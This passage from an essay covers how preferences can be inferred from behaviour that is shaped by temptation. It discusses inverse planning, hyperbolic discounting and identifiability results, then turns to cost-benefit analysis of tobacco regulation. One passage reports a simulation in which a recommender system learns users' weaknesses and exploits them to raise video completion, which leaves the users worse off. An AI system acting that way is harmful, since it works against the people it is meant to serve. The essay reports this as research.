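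The first man's route is odd however much he likes donuts, because the other branch was closer to where he started. Temptation can explain it. Each meal gives one utility on arrival and another a step later, and the model multiplies each by 1/(1 + kd), where d is the number of steps until he receives it. Suppose k is 1, donuts give a pleasure of 10 followed by a discomfort of 6, and the cafe gives 6 followed by 7. At the start, the second branch is four steps away and the cafe is six. The donuts are worth 10/5 − 6/6 = 1 and the cafe is worth 6/7 + 7/8 ≈ 1.7, so he sets off for the cafe. Three steps later, the donuts are worth 10/2 − 6/3 = 3 and the cafe is worth 6/4 + 7/5 = 2.9, so he goes in for donuts.

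He is naive because he didn't foresee this. A sophisticated man with the same tastes knows that the short route will end in donuts worth only 1 to him now. If the long route takes eight steps, the cafe is worth about 1.37 by that route. Going straight to the nearer donut branch, three steps away, is worth 1.3, so he takes the long route to the cafe.

To infer preferences from a route, the computer tries many combinations of utilities, beliefs, k, α and type of planner, and calculates how probable the route would be under each. Two kinds of explanation fit the first man's route. Either he makes a lot of random slips, or he is naive and values the cafe more than the donuts, but not so much more that he would have walked past them. If the noodle shop is closed, another possible explanation for the second man's detour is that he was heading there and didn't know it was closed. The computer can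 report a probability for each explanation instead of picking one.

In another example, the same man ate donuts on two trips and took the long way to the cafe on one. Under a model with only random slips, he prefers donuts and the cafe was a slip. The fuller model gave a probability of 0.59 that he prefers the cafe, because the detour looks like an attempt to avoid temptation and the donuts look like giving in to it. This figure depends partly on the programmer's starting assumptions, and it rises if they make frequent slips less likely.

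### What fifty judges can confirm

Evans and colleagues then showed the three trips to 50 people, and 54% said that the man preferred the cafe. This is weak support for the model's 0.59, although the researchers treat the two figures as agreeing. With 50 judges the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so people in general could be evenly split. (The researchers give a margin of 7 points, which looks like one standard error.) The 54% is also a share of judges, whereas the 0.59 is a level of confidence. If every judge had been 59% sure of the cafe and had named the likelier option, all 50 would have named the cafe.

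The judges' explanations are more informative. In one experiment, 120 people had already seen the man go to the cafe twice and knew that he had the facts right. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which he gave in to temptation or avoided it. In another, 71 people without this background wrote their own explanations. They mentioned temptation less often than other reasons, such as that he didn't know about the nearer branch or liked the other one better. The model ranked the same three kinds of explanation highest for each route. So people sometimes explain behaviour by temptation, but they don't assume it whenever a route looks strange.

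Agreement with human judges can show that a model interprets behaviour roughly as people do, but not that the interpretation is correct, because the man is only a line on a map and has no real preferences. The judges' answers may also reflect a belief that people ought to prefer vegetables. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe found that people's moral views affect what they think someone values, and views about diet could have the same effect. One could test this by keeping the routes and swapping the signs, so that the man takes the long way to a donut shop to avoid a tempting salad bar. The model would then favour donuts by the same margin. Judges who still said he preferred salad would be relying on their own views about food.

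A woman with anorexia may take a longer route to work to avoid passing a bakery. Her route looks just like the sophisticated man's, and the model would probably infer that she values not eating. Many judges who accepted the model's inference about the donuts would reject this one. Evans and colleagues want researchers to develop standards other than human judgement, but they don't propose one.

### Alice's paper and Bob's cigarettes

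In an essay on how inverse planning can go wrong, the machine-learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans describe Alice, who has nine days to write a paper. Writing it lowers her utility by 1, having written it raises her utility by R, and finishing early is very slightly better than finishing late. She writes it on the last day. A planner who never slipped would write it on the first day or not at all. If a computer infers her preferences with a model that allows only for random slips, by the sixth day it gives a very high probability that Alice doesn't care about the paper. When she writes it, frequent slips become the best explanation, and the estimate of R returns to about where it started. A model that also allows for hyperbolic discounting never gives a high probability that she doesn't care.

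A smoker who means to quit has no deadline for doing so. If a model allows only for random slips, each year of smoking makes it look more certain that she doesn't care about quitting. A model that also allows for naive procrastination avoids this mistake but doesn't establish that she does care. A contented smoker and a naive one who is always about to quit would both still be smoking after ten years, so the delay alone doesn't show which she is.

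Programmers usually judge a model by how well it predicts, and this can lead them to choose the wrong one. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach a goal on the hundredth. Similarly, a smoker might chew nicotine gum she dislikes for 99 days to be free of cigarettes. A model that assumes she loves gum would predict her behaviour correctly on 99 days out of 100. But if a pill that did the same job in a day became available, the model would wrongly predict that she would go on chewing.

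The available records often cover many people briefly instead of a few people for years, which makes it even harder to work out what each person wants. Suppose 80 out of 100 current or former smokers in a town buy a pack on any given day. Perhaps 80 of them buy one every day and the other 20 have quit, or perhaps all 100 are trying to quit and each manages one day in five. An observer would have to follow individuals to tell which is true.

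Steinhardt and Evans also describe Bob, who would go on smoking even if a treatment that worked for everyone became available. He may be in denial about the harm, or think he will go back to smoking whatever happens. They say an AI system helping Bob shouldn't offer him cigarettes at random moments. In their view, holding back in this way isn't paternalistic, because his behaviour doesn't show that he values smoking. They think people use what they know about addiction to judge what Bob values. A standard algorithm wouldn't reach the right answer even with unlimited data on what he would do in other situations.

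They are right that "Bob values smoking" could predict everything he does and still be false, but nothing in the story shows that it *is* false. If Bob thinks he would relapse after a treatment that works for everyone, he has a false belief, which an observer could detect by offering him a bet. If he understands the treatment perfectly and still refuses it, he is much like Frankfurt's willing addict, who would turn down a pill that ended his craving. The advice about cigarettes is sensible in either case, since even a contented smoker can ask for a cigarette when he wants one.

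### One habit and many possible rankings

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sets the practical difficulties aside by supposing that an observer has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any series of experiences. The observer must use this table to find a reasonable account of what she wants. Christiano calls this the "easy goal inference problem" and thinks it is wide open. Perfect prediction would only allow a machine to imitate her, so the grocery app would order a pack whenever she would have bought one. To help her do better, the programmer needs a model of her mistakes, which Christiano calls "the main affair". More accurate predictions can't provide this model, because the table doesn't identify which of her actions are mistakes. He grants that simple models of error work well enough in narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to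 another.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a strong version of this point. They divide a person into a reward function, which gives what she wants, and a planner, which turns her wants into behaviour and contains all her biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. Their proof is about people in general, but applied to a smoker it allows at least these accounts of the same purchases:

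- She likes smoking and does what she likes.
- She hates smoking and reliably does what she hates.
- She has no preferences at all, and just buys cigarettes.

The last two accounts are absurd, and scientists often avoid absurd explanations by choosing the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any account that fits must contain enough information to generate her behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. All three accounts are close to this minimum. For the first, a programmer can describe what she does in every situation, award a point whenever she does it, and say that she maximises points. A sensible account would be longer, because it must also specify where she is biased and by how much.

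They only conjecture that sensible accounts are longer, though they support this with the variety of human biases and the difficulty of specifying them exactly. But even if the conjecture were false, simplicity would not be enough to identify the sensible account. On one account, the smoker wants to quit and present bias holds her back. If we reverse all her wants and make her planner pursue the opposite of what she wants, she behaves exactly as before, and the new account is longer by little more than two minus signs.

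In practice, nobody thinks that smokers systematically pursue what they hate. If a smoker finds her keys, takes the shortest way to the shop and counts her change, an observer can reasonably assume that she is good at getting what she wants in most of her life. This assumption rules out the last two accounts. It doesn't settle whether she likes smoking or is present-biased and would rather quit, because she would be competent at these everyday tasks either way. To tell which is true, the observer has to assume something more specific about which of her actions are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and argue that people must share many of them, since they often agree about what others want.

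Evidence about how a person reached a decision may help show what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, also called Alice, who has a very strong hand and stays in against Bob. She may want to win his money. Or she may want Bob, judge from his confident manner that his hand is even better, and hope to flatter him by letting him win. An observer who could see that she decided by calculating the odds on the cards would conclude that she wanted the money. Similarly, Bernheim and Rangel look for the process that leads an addict to use, and argue that it rests on a false forecast of pleasure. But the observer has to know what the inner signals mean, and it is much harder to establish that a burst of dopamine is a forecast than to read a line of code labelled "odds".

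### When the observer knows how she discounts

Skalse and Abate (2025) show in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that an observer who makes all the right assumptions and knows exactly how a smoker discounts the future may still be unable to work out what she wants. Besides naive and sophisticated people, they consider resolute people, who stick to their first plan. Suppose someone wants to join a gym and exercise, but will no longer want to exercise when the time comes. A naive person joins but doesn't exercise, a sophisticated person foresees this and doesn't join, and a resolute person joins and exercises.

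Suppose the smoker gives the future half as much weight as the present, and the observer has watched her long enough to know that a cigarette is worth exactly +1 to her when she smokes it. The cigarette could bring a pleasure of 5 and a later harm of 8, which she counts as 4, or a pleasure of 1 and no harm. If she weighted the present and the future equally, she would abstain in the first case and smoke in the second. Watching her for longer won't show which case is true, because she behaves identically in both.

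Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of ambiguity arises in nearly every setting with a limited number of steps. Even with unlimited data, an observer can't in general tell what a person would do if she discounted differently. This is true whether she is resolute, naive or sophisticated. It is a serious problem for anyone trying to infer what a smoker would prefer without her present bias.

A choice made in advance would help show what a smoker prefers. On Sunday she discounts both the pleasure and the harm of Thursday's cigarette by half, so she would turn it down if the harm is greater and accept it if the pleasure is greater. Regret at bedtime is weaker evidence, because it suggests only that she expects some harm.

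### Menus, words and buttons

Advance choices also help in Gul and Pesendorfer's model, where a tempted person picks the option with the highest total of u (how good it would be as the only option) and v (how tempting it is). Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, proves that an observer can learn nothing about the ranking by u from choices made under temptation, because those choices always fit the opposite ranking too. For example, the woman smoked because gum (a u of 4 and a v of 0) totalled 4 and the cigarette (a u of 1 and a v of 5) totalled 6. If gum had a u of 1 and a v of 3, and the cigarette a u of 4 and a v of 2, the totals would be the same and so would every choice she made between them.

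The observer can tell the two cases apart by asking her to compare menus, for example by asking whether she would like the cigarettes removed. With the first set of numbers she would say yes, because having only gum in the house is worth 4 to her and having both is worth 1. With the second she would say no, because gum alone is worth 1 and both are worth 6 − 3, or 3. There are over a million possible menus with 20 items, but Milli shows that the observer needn't ask about all of them. The number of questions he needs grows only a little faster than the square of the number of items.

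This works if the person foresees her temptations and takes them into account when she answers, which a naive smoker would not do. Milli also has to assume that the earlier ranking is the one to recover, but the earlier ranking of the woman with anorexia, who wanted her kitchen locked, was a poor guide to her welfare.

An observer can also learn from what people say, but needs a model of why they say it. Milli treats all kinds of feedback, from spoken instructions to switching a robot off, as choices among the things a person could have done instead. A smoker who tells her doctor that she wants to quit could have said that she doesn't, but that might have been embarrassing. Suppose 90% of smokers who want to quit would tell a doctor so, as would 50% of those who don't. If the observer starts at even odds, her statement raises the probability that she wants to quit only to 64%. Now suppose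 she asks her brother never to buy her cigarettes again, and that 90% of smokers who want to quit would do this, but only 10% of those who don't. Starting from the same even odds, her request raises the probability to 90%.

Websites can collect statements at the moment people are choosing. Milli applied this idea to Twitter, using data on millions of users. She assumed that a user who presses a button like "don't show me this" doesn't value the post, then used these rare presses to learn how to interpret likes, clicks and other common signals. The assumption is reasonable for most posts, and much safer than assuming that people value everything they click on. But a man who is ashamed of desiring men might press the button on every post about a gay couple and still read them all. Anyone relying on the button would treat his reading as a lapse, though it may better reflect what he wants.

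### Users who can't stop scrolling

Most recommendation systems still learn mainly from clicks and viewing time. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a platform that wants to make its users better off but can see only how much they use it. The users have inconsistent preferences, so some spend a long time on the platform and get very little out of it. Some changes to the platform raise use steadily until people quit "cold turkey".

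An example with invented numbers shows how both can happen. A man opens an app to read a message worth 5 to him. After reading it, he gets drawn into watching a video with probability p, and after each video he gets drawn into another with the same probability. Each video wastes time worth 1. If p is 0.75, he watches three videos on average and gains 2 overall. If the platform makes the videos harder to resist and p rises to 0.8, he watches four and gains 1. At 0.9 he would watch nine and lose 4, so if he sees this coming he deletes the app. Until then, the platform's records show only that his use is increasing.

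If the platform had instead made the videos good enough to be worth watching, he would also have watched more, and he would have been better off. Kleinberg and colleagues find that more use can mean happier or unhappier users, depending on how the content changed. This suggests that a platform should look at what it changed as well as how much people watched.

*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) simulates a system that recommends one video a day from 1,000. Each video appealed partly to a user's preferences and partly to weaknesses such as susceptibility to cliffhangers. When the system had complete information about the users and picked the video they were most likely to finish, they finished about 77% of them but were worse off than if they had done something else. When it picked the video they would value most, they finished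 only about 46% and were better off. Gorman and Armstrong built this conflict between what users finish and what they value into the simulation, so the results don't show how large it is on real platforms.

Their simulation does raise a worry about inverse planning itself, which is that a system can exploit the biases it learns. A system that at first knew only a user's preferences showed him fairly suitable videos. Its goal was to get him to finish videos, so as it learned his weaknesses, its choices became worse for him. Similarly, a grocery app that learns that a smoker gives in on Tuesdays after a bad day at work could leave her alone then or send her a discount on cigarettes. Gorman and Armstrong therefore think it safer for a machine to learn people's values directly than to learn their biases first and deduce their values from those.

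Users can try to train a recommendation system by refusing tempting videos until it stops offering them. In the model in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), this works only for users who look far enough ahead. Such a user gives up a fixed amount of time to train the algorithm and then gets what she wants. A short-sighted user keeps watching the tempting videos, and her losses keep growing. Her records then look like those of someone who loves the videos, so the people with the worst self-control problems are those whose clicks are the least reliable evidence of what they want.

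Researchers have recently looked for ways to give users' stated wishes more weight. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young American adults designed news feeds for imaginary people based on those people's stated values. The study concludes that ranking posts by stated preferences could usefully complement ranking by engagement. That seems plausible, but people don't feel temptation when choosing for an imaginary person, and they may design a more high-minded feed than they would read themselves. *Compass* (2026) instead asks users to reflect while they look at their own feeds. It notes that building a feed from scratch takes a lot of effort and that people find it hard to say accurately what they want.

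*Behavior Latticing* (2026) objects to designers choosing a higher aim, such as learning or empowerment, and applying it to everyone. It tries to infer each user's motives from what she does across many situations. This avoids imposing the designer's aims, but Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies, because a motive is no easier to observe than a preference, and someone has to assume which of her actions express it.

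### Language models and the student who wants the answer

Companies train AI assistants partly on people's ratings of the assistants' answers. Chen (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared such ratings with what the raters said they cared about. In the data, 1,396 people said how much each of seven qualities mattered to them and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models. Features that the survey didn't mention, such as length, formatting and the language of refusals, were at least as closely linked to the ratings as text-based measures of the seven qualities.

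Chen also found that people who cared about a quality favoured responses from models that *other* people perceived as strong on it. The mismatch appeared only when he measured the quality by features of the text, so at least part of the apparent gap between stated and revealed preferences came from how he described the options. Someone who says she values clear answers may be right about herself, even if a formula for clarity doesn't predict her ratings. The people in Chen's study also had no obvious temptation to resist, so their ratings are a poor model of a smoker's purchases.

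*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) offers a closer parallel in a student who is learning a new subject and keeps asking an assistant for direct answers. Her requests suggest she wants answers, but her stated goal is to learn. The paper raises the questions of which should prevail and how a system should treat habits that people might not endorse on reflection. It also points out that preferences change, so a system that correctly identified what she wanted in September may be out of date by December.

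A model that allows only for random slips would imply that she doesn't care about learning, as it did with Alice and her paper. But attributing every request to temptation would be just as hasty, because she may already understand the method and want to check her result. The assistant's designers could get better evidence by letting her choose at the start of term whether it should give hints before answers, and by asking her again after an exam. They would still have to decide what it should do when she switches the hints off at midnight before a deadline.

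## Counting smokers' lost pleasure in public decisions

A government agency that wants to restrict cigarettes also has to decide whose wishes to serve and express its answer in money. Since 1993, a presidential order has required American agencies to estimate the costs and benefits of any major regulation. If a rule leads people to smoke less, their health improves, but they also go without cigarettes they would have smoked, and the agency has to decide how much of a loss that is.

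Economists measure smokers' lost pleasure as a loss of *consumer surplus*, the difference between the most a person would pay for something and the price she pays. A smoker who would pay up to $14 for a $10 pack gets a surplus of $4. The *offset* is the share of smokers' health gain that their lost enjoyment cancels.

In an invented example, a rule gives smokers a health gain of 100 and costs firms and the government 30. If the offset for smokers' lost pleasure is 0, the rule has a net benefit of 70. An offset of 50 reduces the net benefit to 20, and an offset of 90 produces a net loss of 20.

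An agency that uses an offset of 0 percent assumes that smokers give up nothing worth having. That is true of a smoker whose cigarettes only relieve a craving she would be glad to lose, but not of one who wants to quit and will still miss the cigarette after dinner. An offset of 50 percent could mean that every smoker gives up pleasures worth half the health she gains, or that half of smokers lose nothing while the other half smoke because they like it and lose as much as they gain. An offset of 90 percent implies that smoking was almost worth the harm to smokers' health. For Becker and Murphy's rational smoker, it was fully worth the harm, which she had already counted when she chose to smoke. If a tax makes her stop, she loses more than she gains, so the offset is over 100 percent.

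### The dispute over graphic warning labels

Levy, Norton and Smith (2016), in *Tobacco Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, describe how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with smokers' lost enjoyment. (Helen Levy is an economist, not the philosopher Neil Levy.) In 1995 the FDA proposed making it harder for minors to buy cigarettes. It counted no lost enjoyment, reasoning that adults could still buy as many cigarettes as they liked. The Supreme Court ruled that the agency had no authority over cigarettes. Congress gave it that authority in 2009 and required graphic warning labels on every pack.

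When the FDA proposed the labels in 2010, it cut the estimated health benefits to smokers in half to offset their lost pleasure. It took the figure from a 2002 study of the tobacco industry's legal settlement with the states, though according to Levy and colleagues, that study left open how to value lost pleasure. A coalition of health groups called the idea of an offset "wholly improper and inappropriate", and an economist working for the tobacco companies called the method arbitrary. The economist Frank Chaloupka wanted an offset of at most 10%, but didn't explain why he chose that limit. W. Kip Viscusi, whom tobacco companies had paid for his comment, argued that smokers know the risks and may even overestimate them.

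In the final rule of 2011, the FDA used offsets ranging from 10% to 93%. It also tried a method that needed no offset, based on how much smokers would pay for help with quitting. That amount should reflect both the health they expect to gain and the pleasure they expect to lose. The resulting net benefits were smaller than the agency's highest estimate of the costs. But a present-biased smoker will pay too little for such help, because she pays now and enjoys the health later. The method therefore assumes that smokers weigh the future correctly, which was the point in dispute.

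A federal court blocked the labels in 2012 because the FDA had not shown that they would reduce smoking at all, so the court never ruled on the offset. The FDA used offsets of 67% to 84% for a 2014 proposal to regulate e-cigarettes and cigars. In the final 2016 version, it calculated only how large the benefits would have to be to justify the costs.

Song, Brown and Glantz had meanwhile opposed the offset in a paper on the labels. Their announcement, published by the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2013), said that the FDA had grossly overestimated the cost of reducing smoking. They objected that consumer surplus treats what people would pay for something as a complete measure of its value. They also criticised the theory of rational addiction for assuming that smokers foresee everything, stick to their plans and regret nothing. Nine economists joined the opposition in *An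 evaluation of the FDA's analysis of the costs and benefits* (Chaloupka, Warner and colleagues, 2014), including Schelling, who had written about the man who ground up his cigarettes and then went looking for a shop to buy more.

In 2015 Chaloupka, Jonathan Gruber and Kenneth Warner argued that the FDA should not count lost pleasure as a cost at all. They considered smoking irrational because most smokers started young, often without fully understanding the consequences, and most regret it.

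These are good reasons to doubt that smokers' spending shows what smoking is worth to them, but they don't show that smoking is worth nothing. A woman who started thoughtlessly at fifteen may still enjoy a cigarette at fifty, even if she regrets having started. Slides from Economics for Health (2012) even suggest that most of the lost surplus could count as a benefit, since quitters no longer pay for an addiction they would rather break and can enjoy spending the money on other things. But surplus is what remains after subtracting the price, so the calculation already includes the $10 a quitter saves on each pack. Adding the full value of what she buys with it would count the money twice.

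### Measuring the mistake

Levy and colleagues reject an offset of zero. They argue that if smokers choose badly, economists should estimate how badly and value the change in smoking as an unbiased smoker would. For this purpose, they treat mistakes from ignorance, inattention and present bias the same way. They write *b* for the size of the mistake in dollars per pack.

Suppose that a pack costs $10 and does $6 of harm that the smoker ignores, so that b is $6. A $6 tax makes her give up the packs that she valued at between $10 and $16. If those values are evenly spread, she loses $3 of enjoyment per pack on average and avoids $6 of harm, so the offset is 50%. With a $3 tax she gives up only packs that she valued at less than $13, and the offset is 25%. With a $12 tax it reaches 100%, and beyond that the tax does her more harm than good. For a tax of t, the formula is

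offset = t / 2b

The FDA's original figure of one half is therefore right if the tax exactly corrects the mistake, but no single offset is right for every policy. The result also depends on how demand responds to price. Levy and colleagues calculate that if a tax halves smoking, the usual assumption of a straight-line demand curve can overstate the change in welfare by about a third.

The formula applies only to a smoker who ignores the harm completely. A smoker who considers part of it buys a pack only if the pleasure outweighs that part. With Gruber and Kőszegi's β of 0.9, a present-biased smoker counts nine tenths of the harm, so even a pack she is only just willing to buy gives her enjoyment worth that much. In this simple case, the offset is therefore at least 90%. The FDA cited Gruber's research to defend its offsets. According to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Top Economists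 Tell FDA Its…*, he called this "a misapplication of my work". He could say that 0.9 was only an illustration, and that naive smokers also fail to foresee how much today's pack will make them smoke later. Both points would lower the offset, but neither would bring it to zero.

Nobody can observe b directly. One way to estimate it is to treat some smokers, such as the better educated or the less addicted, as unbiased and compare everyone else with them. But a heavy smoker may like tobacco more than a light smoker does, and this method would count the extra liking as a mistake.

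### An experiment on quitting

Chaloupka, Levy and White (2019), in *Estimating Biases in Smoking Cessation*, used a field experiment to try to measure smokers' mistakes. (This is the same Chaloupka but a different Levy, Matthew.) For 12 weeks, 397 smokers in 16 American metropolitan areas reported each week whether they had smoked in the past seven days. The researchers picked some participants at random to take a saliva test at home and upload photographs of it, and sent field workers to repeat some of the tests.

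To find out whether the smokers expected to abstain, the researchers offered them choices about future weeks, such as $100 if they abstained or a smaller sum whatever they did. A woman who values the conditional $100 at $60 seems to give herself about a 60% chance of abstaining. But she might also value it because it would push her to abstain, as the gym members valued a bonus for each visit. The researchers later paid the smokers for abstaining in randomly chosen weeks and compared what they did with what they had forecast. In the second month, the researchers also offered two thirds of the smokers at least $20 for every week without cigarettes, with a one in four chance of $100 instead.

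The smokers overestimated their chance of abstaining in a given week by about 29 percentage points when no money was at stake, and by about 4 points more for each $100 on offer. No more than 20% abstained in any week. The researchers estimated an average β of 0.67, but the smokers' forecasts implied that they believed it was 0.85. By this measure, 92% of them overestimated their self-control.

The payments in the second month raised abstinence in the third by 5.8 points, an effect the smokers had not expected. Afterwards, those who had received the offer were more pessimistic about abstaining than before. Chaloupka and colleagues see this as a failure to recognise that the payments had helped. But the smokers' earlier forecasts of abstinence had been far too high, so the lower ones were more accurate. A smoker who tried to stop in the second month and failed may have learned how hard stopping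 is.

Chaloupka and colleagues estimate that, judged by the smokers' long-run preferences, continuing to smoke cost them an average of $414 a week, or about $80 a pack. This is a net loss after counting the enjoyment. The estimate seems too high, because the same paper cites an earlier one that puts the total private cost at $33 a pack. Inflation can't explain the gap, though freedom from craving might explain some of it. The figure depends on a model of addiction as well as on the participants' behavior, and there was little evidence on how they responded to payments above $50. The participants were also richer and better educated than American smokers in general, and 34% were men, compared with 55% nationally.

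The estimate of β suggests that a smoker who understands the harm counts about two thirds of it, so the offset for a pack she is only just willing to buy is also about two thirds. Her naivety lowers that figure because she overlooks the later packs that this one makes more likely. Although the experiment is good evidence against treating smokers as rational planners, it gives little reason to ignore what they enjoy.

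### Smokers who want to quit and smokers who don't

Estimates of β varied a good deal between participants, but everyone who buys cigarettes in the same shop pays the same tax. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a $3 tax leads two women to buy six packs a week instead of seven. One had been ignoring $6 of harm in each pack. On the pack she gives up, she loses about $1.50 of enjoyment but avoids the $6 of harm, so she gains $4.50. The other had counted all the harm and still preferred to smoke, so she loses $1.50. The tax's total gains exceed its total losses if more than a quarter of smokers are like the first woman.

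Each woman also pays $18 a week in tax on the packs she still buys. Economists leave this out of the total because the government receives the money and can spend it on something useful. But unless some of it comes back to them, both women are worse off, including the one the tax was meant to help. Smokers who try to quit and fail pay the most, and those with little education fail most often.

An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, defends counting smokers' surplus. It criticises a group of economists, convened by the World Bank in the 1990s, for claiming that ignorance and addiction deprived smokers of the surplus they thought they had. It also quotes a 2000 book in which Chaloupka and three co-authors acknowledged that "Smokers clearly receive benefits from smoking".

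The anti-paternalist argument applies to other pleasures as well as smoking. An official deciding whether to close a ski slope would count the skiers' lost enjoyment as well as the injuries avoided. Skiers know better than the official how much they enjoy skiing, and they accept the risk. If forming a habit in youth and later feeling some regret were enough reason to disregard a smoker's enjoyment, officials could also disregard the pleasure people get from drinking or eating cake. It also seems unfair to charge a ninety-year-old woman more for her evening cigarette because other smokers lack self-control.

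Defenders of cigarette taxes reply that a tax can serve a smoker's own aims. If she plans on Sunday not to smoke on Thursday, a higher price on Thursday helps her do so. That might also be why likely smokers reported being happier where taxes had risen. If she does have such a plan, this is a good answer to the charge that officials are imposing their own values on her. It doesn't apply to the woman of ninety, who has no plan to quit. At most, it shows that the gains to some smokers may be large enough to justify her loss, and an agency can't establish that if it counts her loss as zero.

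Some policies let smokers choose whether to take part. A contented smoker can turn down a payment for quitting or a bank's commitment contract and lose only her share of the cost as a taxpayer. But naive smokers turn down commitment contracts too, so refusing one doesn't prove that a smoker is content.

### The American nicotine limit

In January 2025 the FDA proposed limiting nicotine in cigarettes and some other tobacco products to a level that would make them minimally addictive or not addictive at all. The limit is 0.70 milligrams per gram of tobacco, according to CAsToR (2025), a research centre that studies tobacco regulation and supports the rule. In its economic analysis, *Tobacco Product Standard for Nicotine Yield of Cigarettes*, the agency discusses consumer surplus but declines to estimate whether smokers would gain or lose. It points out, among other things, that most smokers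 became addicted when young and that many regret it. It also treats their regret as showing that what they choose differs from what they find satisfying, but that inference is hasty for the reason given earlier.

The analysis is more helpful on what smokers would lose. They could still buy cigarettes with very little nicotine, or get nicotine from e-cigarettes or gum. Someone who smokes for the nicotine would therefore lose only the difference between a cigarette and the best substitute. Someone who smokes for the taste may lose something too. In studies the FDA cites, people liked cigarettes less as the nicotine fell, and rated them more highly when told they contained nicotine. After years of smoking, people may be unable to separate the taste from the nicotine.

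The FDA does value the discomfort of withdrawal, at $1.4 billion for the roughly 4.3 million people it expects to give up all tobacco in the first year, or about $330 each. For the worse cases, it assumes a loss of wellbeing like that of an anxiety disorder, most likely lasting three days and at most thirty. If withdrawal were the only obstacle and avoiding it were worth only about $330, the offer of up to $750 in Volpp's trial should have persuaded far more than an extra tenth of smokers to quit. Some of the others may have kept smoking because they would miss it, and the FDA puts no figure on that loss.

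The FDA believes that no reasonable allowance for lost enjoyment would change its conclusion. It estimates the benefits over 40 years at $30.6 trillion, of which about $1.7 trillion comes from fewer deaths from other people's smoke. If nearly all the rest is smokers' own health, subtracting 90% of that health gain for lost enjoyment would still leave over $4 trillion. Even if all of it were subtracted, the benefit to non-smokers would far exceed the other costs. Lost enjoyment would have to exceed smokers' health gain by about 6% to cancel the total, which could happen if most smokers were as rational as Becker and Murphy supposed. So the FDA can avoid deciding how much to subtract here only because it has already rejected that view of smokers.

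The rule isn't in force. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *Advocacy Files Comment Letter on FDA's Nicotine Yield Proposed Rule* (2025) asked the FDA to withdraw it because of the harm to small businesses such as tobacco farms and shops. CAsToR's December 2025 brief still describes it as a proposal. If the FDA issues a final rule, it plans to give the industry two years before the limit takes effect.

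### Britain's generational ban

Britain has chosen a policy that mostly avoids taking cigarettes from people who already smoke. The UK government's *Tobacco and Vapes Bill becomes law* (2026) announced on 29 April that selling tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009 would become illegal. ASH's *The Tobacco and Vapes Act* gives the start date as 1 January 2027. The government's *Tobacco and Vapes Bill Impact assessment* (2024) rejected a complete ban on sales because the government had promised not to stop adults who currently smoke from buying tobacco. It estimated the net benefit of the generational ban at £30.4 billion over 30 years, using a model that counts only the people the ban would prevent from starting to smoke.

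The economist David Cutler and colleagues, whom the FDA quotes, argue that people who never start smoking lose nothing, because they never acquire the taste and can get as much satisfaction from other things. That reasoning can't hold for every acquired taste. A woman who never hears jazz won't miss it, but her life may have been better with it. The argument therefore also depends on the claim that a person's life would be no better with cigarettes. That is plausible for most smokers, given how many wish they had never started, but not for the few who say they would do it again.

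The British government has also considered plainer packaging and leaflets about quitting inside packs. Its *Standardised packaging and pack inserts for tobacco products impact assessment* defends these partly as a remedy for "information failures". Levy and colleagues think smokers mostly know the health risks but may underestimate how hard it is to quit. If a leaflet that repeats public information changes what smokers do, they either didn't know it or weren't using it, and their earlier purchases are a poorer guide to what they want.

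The generational ban will also cover some people who already smoke. About 12% of 16- and 17-year-olds in England smoked in 2023, although shops could not legally sell them cigarettes. If that share has held, roughly one in eight of the first people the ban covers will already smoke when they turn 18. Whatever they would have lost by never starting, they will have a taste for cigarettes by then, and no shop will ever be allowed to sell them any.
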